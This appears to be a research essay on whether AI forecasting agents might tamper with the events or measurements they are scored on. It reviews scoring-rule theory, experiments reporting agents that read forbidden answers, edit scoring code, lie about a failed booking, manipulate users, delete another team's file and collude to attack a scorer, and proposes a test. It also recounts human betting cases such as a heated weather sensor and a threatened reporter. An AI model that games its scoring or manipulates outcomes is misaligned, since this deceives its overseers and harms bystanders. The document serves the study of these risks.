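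In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He model two traders who can each act on an event, for instance by working hard on a project or loafing. They show that the traders still have an incentive to be truthful if the difference in cost between these actions stays within a certain range. The difference may fall outside that range for an AI agent that can send a thousand emails for almost nothing.

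When several traders control an event, they can rig it without communicating. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014), Alice and Bob trade in turn on a contract and then each cast a vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes, and the price starts at 0.50. Under the Brier scoring rule, if Alice raises the price to 0.75, Bob raises it to 1, and both vote "yes", she earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625. Bob could also earn 0.0625 by returning the price to 0.50 and voting "no", so 0.75 is the highest price Alice can set without giving him a reason to do that.

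If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's private evidence favours "yes", she sets this price whenever his chance of trading is above about 5%. The price then carries almost no information about what either of them knows. By design, the model does not cover large elections, where one person's effect is tiny. It may fit two copies of the same trading agent better, since each could work out what the other would do.

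Outcome manipulation remains a problem even when traders hold opposing bets. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses company markets in which optimists and pessimists push the outcome in opposite directions. Their efforts are wasteful and do not fully cancel out.

### Scoring rules that do not reward harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for payments that never make it profitable to harm the principal, who pays for the forecasts. For example, if a company asks its staff whether a product will ship on time, an employee who has predicted a delay can improve a Brier score by causing one. Boutilier (2011) describes their model in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. Forecasters care only about the payment, and they report first and can then act to change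 the probabilities.

Shi and colleagues characterize all the proper scoring rules that avoid this problem. If nothing limits how the forecaster can change the probabilities, then for any given report, the forecaster must never earn more on average when the principal does worse. The payment for an outcome must therefore be a fixed sum plus a nonnegative share of the outcome's value to the principal. Both the sum and the share may depend on the report.

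For the product launch, the company could pay a bonus k for an on-time release and subtract the Brier score. An employee who reports probability r of an on-time release then earns k − (1 − r)² if the product ships on time and −r² if it is late. The smallest bonus that ensures the employee never earns more from a delay is k = 1, the full range of the Brier score. With a smaller bonus, an employee who reports r = 0 would earn more if the product were late.

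Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, find a similar structure for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. Their safe rules give or sell the expert shares in the principal's project, and nobody may bet against the project. These rules can reward the expert for revealing the project's expected value but not, in general, the chance of a particular outcome. A forecaster paid under these rules may therefore have little incentive to provide the detailed probabilities the principal wanted.

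Safety becomes expensive when there are many forecasters. In a market scoring rule, each forecaster revises the current forecast, pays the previous forecaster's score and receives their own. Boutilier explains that the principal therefore pays only for the last forecast. Adding the bonus to this score would have no effect, because each forecaster would both receive it and pay it out.

Suppose the current forecast for an on-time release is 90% and an employee lowers it to 70%. The employee earns 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32 if the release is delayed and loses 0.08 if it is on time. To remove the temptation to cause a delay, the company must give this employee a separate stake of at least 0.40 in an on-time release, and similar stakes to everyone else who might bet on a delay and could cause one. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a safe mechanism with n forecasters must pay on the order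 of n times as much as an unsafe one. They find a similar overpayment when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

A principal who pays forecasters nothing does not reward sabotage, so a fair comparison of scoring rules must require some minimum reward for knowledge. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues say that a rule provides incentive c if no fixed report, made regardless of what the forecaster knows, guarantees an expected payment within c of the best possible. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because a forecaster who always reports 50% gets 0.25 less than the best possible payment whenever the outcome was certain.

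For an AI developer, the factor of n matters little, because training rewards aren't paid in money. Other parts of the model fit an agent less well. The bonus removes the incentive to cause a delay but strengthens the incentive to secure an on-time release by any means. If an on-time release has a 30% chance, an honest agent expects to earn 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, whereas one that forces the release and reports certainty earns 1. Control is therefore worth 0.91, compared with 0.21 without the bonus. The agent could also earn 1 by falsifying the release record, in which case the company would reward it for a product that had not been released.

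The model also counts an action as harmful only if it leads to a worse outcome. The people training a forecaster don't care whether the high in Dallas is 84°F or 86°F, so the rule offers no protection against an agent that tampers with the thermometer, even though the tampering itself is harmful.

Finally, the agent or its operator may have interests outside the score, such as a bet on another exchange. Boutilier shows how to offset a forecaster's stake in the principal's decision when the principal knows the size of that stake. His example is a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if the mayor moves a ceremony indoors. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that when such stakes are unknown, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the outside stakes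 divided by the budget. Both results cover only false reports, so they probably understate the difficulty with an agent that can also act on the event.

### Recursive forecasting

In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards it receives soon after answering. Developers can check a one-month forecast in time to reward its accuracy, but they may have to grade a three-month forecast on how convincing it looks. The model may then learn to make its long-range forecasts persuasive instead of accurate.

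The proposal breaks one long forecast into a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, the developer asks the model on 7 August to predict the forecast it will make on 7 September, and on 7 September to predict the one it will make on 7 October. The developer scores each forecast against the next and only the last against the result. If the model says 30%, then 45%, then 60%, and the candidate wins, the squared errors are 0.0225, 0.0225 and 0.16. With squared error, the best prediction of a later forecast is its average value, which equals the current probability of a win if the later forecasts are honest.

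Temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, also trains each estimate towards the next. Arun instead aims to get a model to use forecasting ability it already has, possibly before any such training. This works only if the model believes the developer will give the rewards as described. A bias the model expects in its later answers can also build up along the chain, although each training step would penalize it.

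One of the two ways Arun identifies of corrupting the final reward is reward signal capture, in which AI systems directly control how rewards are computed and given out. A model that expected this to happen before November would forecast whatever those systems would reward. Because each forecast targets the next one, this would corrupt the earlier forecasts too, back to August. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any AI takeover, and suggests using early warning signs, such as failing safety controls, as the final question.

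Measurement tampering means corrupting the measurements that the developer uses to compute rewards. In the chain from event to model update, this is source tampering, whereas capture affects the scoring program and everything after it. Arun also uses the term more loosely, for a case in which nobody falsifies a measurement. Suppose a developer asks a forecaster which auditing technique will work best, and measures success on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster can recommend a technique that does well on those models but would miss real misbehaviour. This is closer to what Everitt and colleagues call gaming.

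The scheme is most fragile when the agent can act between forecasts. Arun warns that self-fulfilling forecasts, a risk for any forecasting scheme, could then become much harder to deal with. Using the model only for forecasting would reduce this danger but make the model much less useful if months pass between answers.

In an honest chain, the expected squared errors add up to p(1 − p), so for a candidate with a 30% chance of winning, the usual 0.21 is spread over the three steps. An agent can reduce its August error without influencing the election if it keeps its September forecast close to 30%, for example by persuading a pollster to delay a survey. This leaves more uncertainty for the later steps, but a model that maximizes only its next reward has no incentive to avoid this.

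The agent might also collude with its later copies, though Arun is uncertain how serious this risk is. Some evidence suggests that people collude when organizers score their forecasts against other forecasts. Replication Markets, a contest on whether published studies would replicate, gave early prizes for survey answers by comparing them with other participants' answers. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the organizers' report that about a third of the surveys in one round came from a coordinated attack, which did less damage than they had feared.

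### When an incentive becomes a habit

A score that would reward tampering isn't enough to make an agent tamper. Training strengthens only what the model does in some of its attempts, so a model that never tries to influence an event can't learn from the reward for doing so (the exploration problem). FutureWorld produces 2,000 attempts a day, four for each of 500 questions. If the model tried to influence the event in one of every 10,000 attempts, this would happen about every five days, and most of these tries would probably fail.

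However, a language model has already been trained on text about match-fixing and insider trading before it is trained to forecast, so its behaviour does not start out random. It may also have learned to corrupt its score in another task, as some AI agents have done in experiments. Such a model could try tampering often enough for training to reinforce it. It could also tamper as soon as it gets suitable tools, even if it has never been rewarded for tampering in forecasting.

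Training must also credit the right attempt. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts at one live question. Three forecast 1%, and the fourth forces "yes" and forecasts 100%. The first three each receive a reward of −0.98 and the fourth receives 0, which is 0.735 above the mean. If the fourth had instead forced "no" and forecast 0%, its reward would have been only about 0.0001 above the mean. When attempts share an outcome, GRPO with the plain Brier score in effect compares each attempt with a crowd made up of the model's other attempts, and so favours forcing unlikely outcomes. However, the standard version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives the fourth attempt the same credit in both cases.

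The on-time bonus that made the product forecast safe would have no effect here, because all four attempts would receive it. These results change if a simulator gives each attempt its own outcome, because an attempt that makes the likely result certain would then get the credit for it, even if it acted after reporting.

The reward must also arrive within the model's horizon, the period over which training counts an action's consequences. FutureWorld scores each attempt on one question, about a day later. An agent could therefore be rewarded for sending a well-timed email that changed the outcome, but not for spending weeks winning an official's trust to influence next month's questions. People also care less about distant scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes a highly ranked forecaster on a question that could resolve "yes" soon but "no" only after about five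 years. He wrote that he would probably not care about his score by then, which gave him a reason to overstate the chance of "yes". Recursive forecasting corrects this neglect by giving part of the reward for a distant question each month, but it also rewards an agent that can act between forecasts for tampering within the month.

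## Experiments and incidents with AI agents that corrupt their scores

Most evidence on whether AI agents exploit flaws in their scoring comes from tasks other than forecasting, especially coding. It usually concerns reward hacking, which means satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking includes reward tampering, such as rewriting the answer key, but also exploits that don't involve tampering, such as copying a leaked answer.

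*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses in the judge, and changes to the environment, such as altered tests or logs. The Brier score ignores how a forecast is worded, so a forecaster gains nothing from length or flattery. The main ways to game it are therefore to use leaked answers or change the environment.

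### Early experiments

The experiment closest to forecasting, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), used a simple program rather than a language model. The program repeatedly predicted two random numbers and was scored by squared error. Both numbers averaged zero, so the honest prediction was zero for each. However, if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero at the next step. The program could therefore make its next prediction easier by adding at least 0.25 to its current error.

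Ordinary training almost never led the learners to sacrifice accuracy to make later numbers predictable, because each update considered only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made this sacrifice, even though the scoring formula was the same. This supports the warning that a developer who keeps whichever model has the best live record may select for influence that training alone would not reward.

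Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this behaviour by moving learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that when one learner gave up immediate reward, a different learner benefited. This remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where learners could change readers' interests. In that simulation, selection increased the shift in readers only among learners with accuracy above 60%, so good behaviour in a weak forecaster may not show that a stronger one would behave well. But these learners influenced their data through their predictions alone, whereas a forecasting agent with tools would have to notice an opportunity and carry out a separate action.

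Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that began with flattery and led up to one in which a model could alter the code that computed its reward. Some models did so, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this was very rare and followed a carefully designed curriculum. The result concerns tampering with the developer's own scoring program, which is much easier to protect than a public event.

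Williams and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. It discovered this response through random variation in its answers, so the need to stumble on a bad behaviour before training can reinforce it may offer less protection than one might hope.

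One of their settings resembles outcome manipulation. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but a forecasting agent that could email the person who decides an outcome would have a similar way to raise its score.

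The model also learned which users to manipulate. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave those users such encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A forecasting agent could similarly tamper with only the few questions whose outcomes it could influence, and its average behaviour would look normal.

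These ratings arrived within one or two messages, much sooner than most forecasts resolve. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant further increase in harm. The results therefore provide little evidence about schemes that take weeks to succeed.

### Shortcuts in data and code

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents tables of artificial data and asked them to write programs that predict one column. An evaluator scored each program on a public test set, and the researchers later rescored it on a hidden one. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that worked only on the public set:

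- **Repeated sources:** Many rows came from the same source, such as one device, and each source added its own fixed amount to the answer. A program could average the known answers for a source, but the hidden set contained only new sources.
- **Near-copies:** Rows in the public test set had near-copies in the training data with the same answers. The hidden set had none.
- **Coin flips:** The answers were random, so no honest program could expect to beat 50%.

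Two language model judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A third judge, from a different model family, classed 59.5% of runs overall as reward hacking.

In half of the runs, the prompt warned against leakage and similar shortcuts. This lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, which accounted for most of the improvement, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, so ignorance doesn't explain the results.

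The 54.0% figure is better evidence of cheating than the overall rate. Without the warning, an agent could reasonably treat repeated sources as useful information, much as an honest forecaster might note that a company usually misses its deadlines.

None of the three shortcuts required changing the data or the evaluator, so BaitBench is closer to a test of using leaked answers than of tampering. The US standards institute, NIST, calls the use of leaked answers "solution contamination".

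In the coin-flip task, agents frequently opened the test answers and used them to choose between programs, although their instructions forbade it. The judges classed only 16.3% of the runs as hacking, but they did not count this behavior unless it affected the final program. Developers of forecasting agents should therefore expect some agents to read resolved outcomes left in a file they can open.

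*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers tampering as well as leaks. Thirteen models used a command line and Python to do jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. Software checked the logs for signs that a model had read hidden grading data, edited scoring code or faked intermediate results. Such exploits occurred in none of the standard runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% of those by OpenAI's o3 and 13.9% of those by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One model's reasoning trace included the observation that changing the number of iterations would raise its reported speed-up without making the program much faster.

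DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. Its later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. This difference matters because developers also use reinforcement learning to train forecasting agents. However, the two models' entire later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate what caused the gap in their rates.

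Exploits became much more common once a job reached its fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when agents can't verify their own work. If so, shortcuts would be particularly attractive to forecasting agents, which can't check their answers before the event. Thaman also found more exploits in task versions that took more work to complete honestly. Forecasting has an advantage here, because an agent can always submit an honest probability, however hard the question is.

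Restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and adding stricter checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss in task success. Developers can protect stored outcomes and scoring programs in the same way, but not a weather station or a resolver outside their control.

### Cheating rates in newer models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes newer models. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. BaitBench's overall rate of 57.1% therefore doesn't describe AI agents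 in general. But the tasks differ too much for the two sets of figures to show how far models have improved.

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion did free the space, so the measurement was accurate, as it is in outcome manipulation. Unlike a forecasting task, however, this task required the agent to change what was being measured.

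Even a low rate of attempted tampering could matter during training. If an agent tried to tamper in 0.8% of FutureWorld's 2,000 daily attempts, training could reinforce 16 tampering attempts a day. Nobody has measured the real rate for forecasting, which could be lower or higher than in Gray Swan's tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it examined in hacking exercises, counting any run in which a model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it reached an internet service outside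 AISI's systems. That run is a better guide to what an agent might do with a web browser than any test confined to local files.

User reports provide weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave because there is no count of the runs without misbehaviour.

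### Agents that work together

Cheating can spread when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

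Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with no examples to copy (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). Forecasting agents that share research notes could spread a tampering method in the same way, and deleting the resulting forecast would not remove the method from the notes. Copying would probably be slower in forecasting, because an attempt to influence an event may take days to succeed or fail, whereas a visible test shows at once that a cheat has worked.

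In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated without permission, helped one another cheat and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their findings, summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 agents joined the attack, and the most common reason in their reasoning traces was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

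Some of this effort came from the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would fail them if they had clearly cheated, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. A forecasting agent could similarly tamper because of a false belief about how a question will resolve, even if the actual scoring gave it no reason to. It could learn the rules without breaking into anything, because prediction markets publish them.

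The incident shows that agents can spend days on a scheme to influence a score, which shorter tests can't show. But the investigators examined mainly one week of activity, most of it by a single internal model, and reasoning traces don't always reveal why a model acts. The agent that started the communication had also concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately, a problem forecasters don't face.

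### The missing experiment

A search of the literature found no experiment in which an AI agent could use tools to influence an event it also had to forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses predictions that influence their own outcomes, but only in theory. Hudson's small networks could influence a decision only through their forecasts.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulated town. Suppose an agent must forecast on Monday whether a bakery will sell out of rye bread on Friday, and the simulator sets the chance at 30%. The agent can read past sales and buy market reports. In randomly chosen copies of the town, the bakery also takes online orders, so the agent could buy every loaf. Buying them all before forecasting would improve its expected Brier score by 0.21, as in the earlier example.

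The researchers would tell the agent what an order costs in points deducted from its reward. The best choice then depends on the version of the town:

| Version of the town | Cost of buying all the bread | What maximizes the score |
|---|---|---|
| No online orders | Not applicable | Forecasting only |
| Cheap orders | 0.05 | Buying the bread |
| Expensive orders | 0.30 | Forecasting only |
| Cheap orders, but the question is about another shop | 0.05 | Forecasting only |

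An agent that buys the bread in all three versions with online orders is not responding to the score. It may have misunderstood the task or use every tool it has. Some agents should also receive an explicit rule against influencing events, so that a purchase clearly breaks their instructions.

An agent that doesn't tamper with the bread may not have noticed that it could. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits that software can detect and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. Here, a log of orders would show tampering without a judge, and telling some agents that orders affect the outcome would distinguish agents that refuse to tamper from those that don't notice they can.

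The researchers should count orders instead of looking for suspiciously good scores. If an agent forced the outcome in one attempt out of 100, its average Brier score would improve by 0.0021. An honest forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level would require about 120,000 independent questions in each group.

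A second stage would test whether agents that can tamper during training learn to do it habitually. One group would train in towns where orders can empty the bakery's shelves. A control group would train in towns where the bakery bakes extra loaves to meet any order, so buying bread cannot change the result. Both groups would receive their rewards only after the simulated Friday, with other tasks in between. After training, they would face new events and tools, such as a council vote they could influence by email. If the first group tampered more often there too, it would have learned something more general than buying bread.

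The delay might not prevent this learning if the researchers store each attempt until its reward arrives, as FutureWorld does. Noise could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the agent could only advertise a rival bakery, lowering the chance of selling out from 30% to 20%. As calculated earlier, the advertising would improve its expected score by 0.05, while luck alone typically moves an honest score by about 0.18. The researchers should therefore vary how strongly the agent can influence the event. They should also compare attempts that share a town with attempts that each have their own, since GRPO assigns credit differently in the two cases.

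A simulation cannot show how an agent would treat events outside the computer, and the agent may suspect that the bakery is a test. Researchers could follow up with harmless real events that they control, such as whether a page on their website will get more than 100 visits by Friday. The agent could attract visitors, which would be outcome manipulation, or alter the visit counter if it had access, which would be source tampering. The reward would then depend on a real event several days later, and the researchers could tell from the website's logs which method the agent had used.

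## Cases of events and measurements altered to win bets

Outside the laboratory, the evidence on tampering comes from people who bet. By the 1920s, gambling syndicates in large US cities were running daily pools on the temperature and settling them with the government figures printed in newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a 1929 press report that gamblers in St. Louis and other cities had offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. Weather betting is big business again. Gil reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category is on pace for $1.1 billion a year.

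Four recent cases, from October 2025 to April 2026, are well documented. In two, someone seems to have falsified a measurement. In the third, bettors tried to make a reporter change his story, and in the fourth, a chief executive brought about the event himself.

### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket's questions on the day's high temperature for 6, 15 and 18 April 2026 all depended on a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by Météo-France, the national weather service. The contract on a high of 18°C on 6 April alone drew 632 traders and $172,000 in volume, according to Struct.

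Mealha writes in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that the sensor reportedly stands near the edge of the airport. In DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, says that anyone holding a portable heat source near the sensor's housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees without leaving an obvious trace. It is less clear how close a member of the public can get. In NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the only person who calls the station publicly accessible is a Discord user making a joke.

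At around 7 p.m. on 6 April, the temperature reading jumped by about 4°C and then fell back. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature on 15 April reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and had begun to fall when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Each spike became the day's official high. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so the second spike looks more like heat at the sensor than an edited temperature figure, but the humidity drop doesn't identify the source of the heat.

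Bettors staked about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, more than double the usual volume for each day. On 6 April an account less than a month old staked $735 on 21°C and won nearly $14,000, which implies a price of about five cents per one-dollar contract. It made another $2,200 by betting against 18°C. These figures come from DL News, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the winning bet was on 22°C, and Mealha puts the profit at almost €30,000.

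On 15 April an account called xX25Xx bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18°C and made $21,398. The implied price was just over half a cent per dollar of payout, so other traders must have thought 18°C was more than 99% certain. The payout alone proves little, because someone who buys a lot of long shots will win one now and then. The size of the bet is more suspicious, because it was 20 times the account's typical wager. The user later deleted the account.

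Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed the first spike and alerted Météo-France, but a second followed nine days later at the same station, affecting the same kind of contract. Hallali also reported the odd data, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump on 15 April. Météo-France's technicians then inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. It cited the sensor data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments.

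That complaint is the best evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor. The hairdryer story in most of the headlines comes from speculation on Infoclimat's forum, and nobody has confirmed it yet. A winning bet also doesn't prove that the bettor touched the instrument, since an accomplice or a stranger with their own bet could have done it.

Mealha reports that Polymarket let the results stand and gave no refunds. From 19 April, it settled questions about Paris temperatures using the station at Le Bourget, another airport. This replaced a suspect instrument, but the bets still depended on a single thermometer. Using the median reading from three stations would have excluded both spikes.

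The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened the criminal inquiry on 4 May and gave it to the national office against cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, ANJ. The inquiry was still open in the summer, and in mid-July the regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". It added that Polymarket had no system for checking the identity of its French and European users, which makes it much harder to identify the person behind a winning account.

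On 16 July the ANJ ordered internet providers in France to block Polymarket. Its legal ground was the promotion of illegal gambling, but the concerns it cited included the risk of manipulated bets (Kar-Gupta, 2026, *France blocks access to Polymarket website*).

### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025 Polymarket users put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. The answer depended on an interactive map of the front drawn by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The institute makes the map for officials, soldiers and the press, and objects to its use in settling bets. Anyone who could edit the map could decide the market without affecting the fighting.

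Someone edited a map of Ukraine's front line to show a false Russian advance in Myrnohrad while Polymarket users were betting on the town. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance stayed on the map until the bet had resolved and then disappeared. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, it covered a key intersection, and nothing else suggested that Russian troops had reached that point. Ukraine was still fighting for Myrnohrad after the market had paid out.

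The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), issued on 17 November, confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, but did not mention betting. The exact timing is uncertain because 404 Media puts the advance just before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, well before that night began. The same time on the 16th would fit, since that was 5:48 a.m. in Washington.

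Some bettors made profits of up to 33,000%, having paid about a third of a cent for each dollar they received. It is not known whether the editor was among them. On 18 November the institute removed one researcher's name from the map's credits and from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. The institute did not confirm this, and no published evidence shows that he placed a bet or took money from anyone who did.

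The institute apologized and pointed out that it had removed the edit before the next day's work began, so the error never entered its assessments. That was quick enough for a military analyst, but Polymarket had already paid the winners. The institute now puts a note on the map while edits are under way and another once the day's version is final. A market whose rules required the resolver to wait for the second note would be safer against a brief false edit, though not against one the institute failed to notice.

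Some bettors also suspect earlier edits. They point to 29 October, when the institute's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk shortly before a market resolved, while two rival maps did not. This evidence is much weaker, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line and the institute has not disowned that change.

### The missile report from Beit Shemesh

Polymarket users also bet on whether Iran would strike Israel on 10 March 2026. Missiles that Israel intercepted did not count, even if the debris did damage. That day something exploded in a forest about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and The Times of Israel's military correspondent reported in a short post that a missile had hit open ground. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile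 strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) supports Fabian's account with an interview and with messages that its reporters reviewed.

Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed Polymarket questions. "No" would win if no one could confirm a strike within 48 hours. Fabian's post was important evidence for "yes", and anyone with his email address could try to get him to change it.

The first person to write to Fabian did so that same day, politely asking him to correct the post and saying the object was a fragment of an interceptor. The sender also asked Fabian to tell him if he knew otherwise, and Fabian replied that it was a warhead. A second man wrote the next day and kept pressing him. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian agreed that the military had intercepted the missile. The forgery might have swayed voters even if Fabian never changed the post.

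Next, a journalist at another outlet asked Fabian to alter the report on behalf of an acquaintance. The acquaintance turned out to have bets on Polymarket and had offered the journalist part of the winnings. On 15 March, a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian death threats that included details about his family, and said Fabian was about to cost him $900,000.

Fabian told The Washington Post that he considered giving in to the bettors because the detail mattered to almost no one else. But he decided that they would only come back with other demands, so he went to the police and then to his editor. The post stayed unchanged, and the threats failed. Polymarket banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities. That same week, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban some bets on government actions, prompted at least partly by earlier bets on Venezuela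 and Iran.

About $200,000 was at stake when 10 March ended. Because Polymarket kept the market open while the token holders argued, bettors could add another $7 million, and by 16 March one trader stood to win $1.6 million if the answer was "yes". Most of the motive for threatening Fabian therefore arose after the explosion.

The bettors may have believed what they told Fabian. He relied on the size of the blast and on what the military had told him, and when The Washington Post asked the military for more information, a spokesperson had none. Readers who think a report is wrong should be free to write to its author, even if they have bet money on it, but that freedom doesn't cover the forged screenshot, the bribe or the threats.

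Of the four cases, this one is closest to what a forecasting agent could do with ordinary tools, although it involved human bettors. An agent that could send email could have written the first message, and a developer reading its logs might not be able to tell whether that message was an honest correction or the start of a campaign.

### The end of an earnings call

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, held its quarterly call with investors on 30 October 2025. Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words the speakers would use, a type of betting that traders call a mention market. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, closed by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

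Everyone who had bet that Armstrong would say those words won. The $84,000 is the amount bettors staked, not a profit that Armstrong is known to have made. The episode became public immediately because he said the words in front of his investors. Fortune (2025) treated it as a meme and asked whether market manipulation was funny.

The head of a cryptocurrency company provided a small but clear example of outcome manipulation when he said five terms that people had bet on. He did say the words, so any transcript would be accurate and checking a second source could not have exposed him. Had he worked the terms into his answers, nobody would have noticed, because someone in his position talks about them anyway. Athletes who fix a small event within a match for bettors are similarly hard to detect, since such events also happen in ordinary play.

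The stunt did not put an end to such questions, as FutureWorld's 2026 example about Google's earnings call shows.

### Common features

The rules settled each bet mostly on a single person or record, although better evidence was often available, such as the neighbouring weather stations around Paris and the rival maps of Ukraine. These sources were also quick to change, since a false edit takes minutes and reading out five words takes seconds. The people who controlled the sources had no strong reason to guard them, because a brief error on a map or in a minor news item would normally do them little harm.

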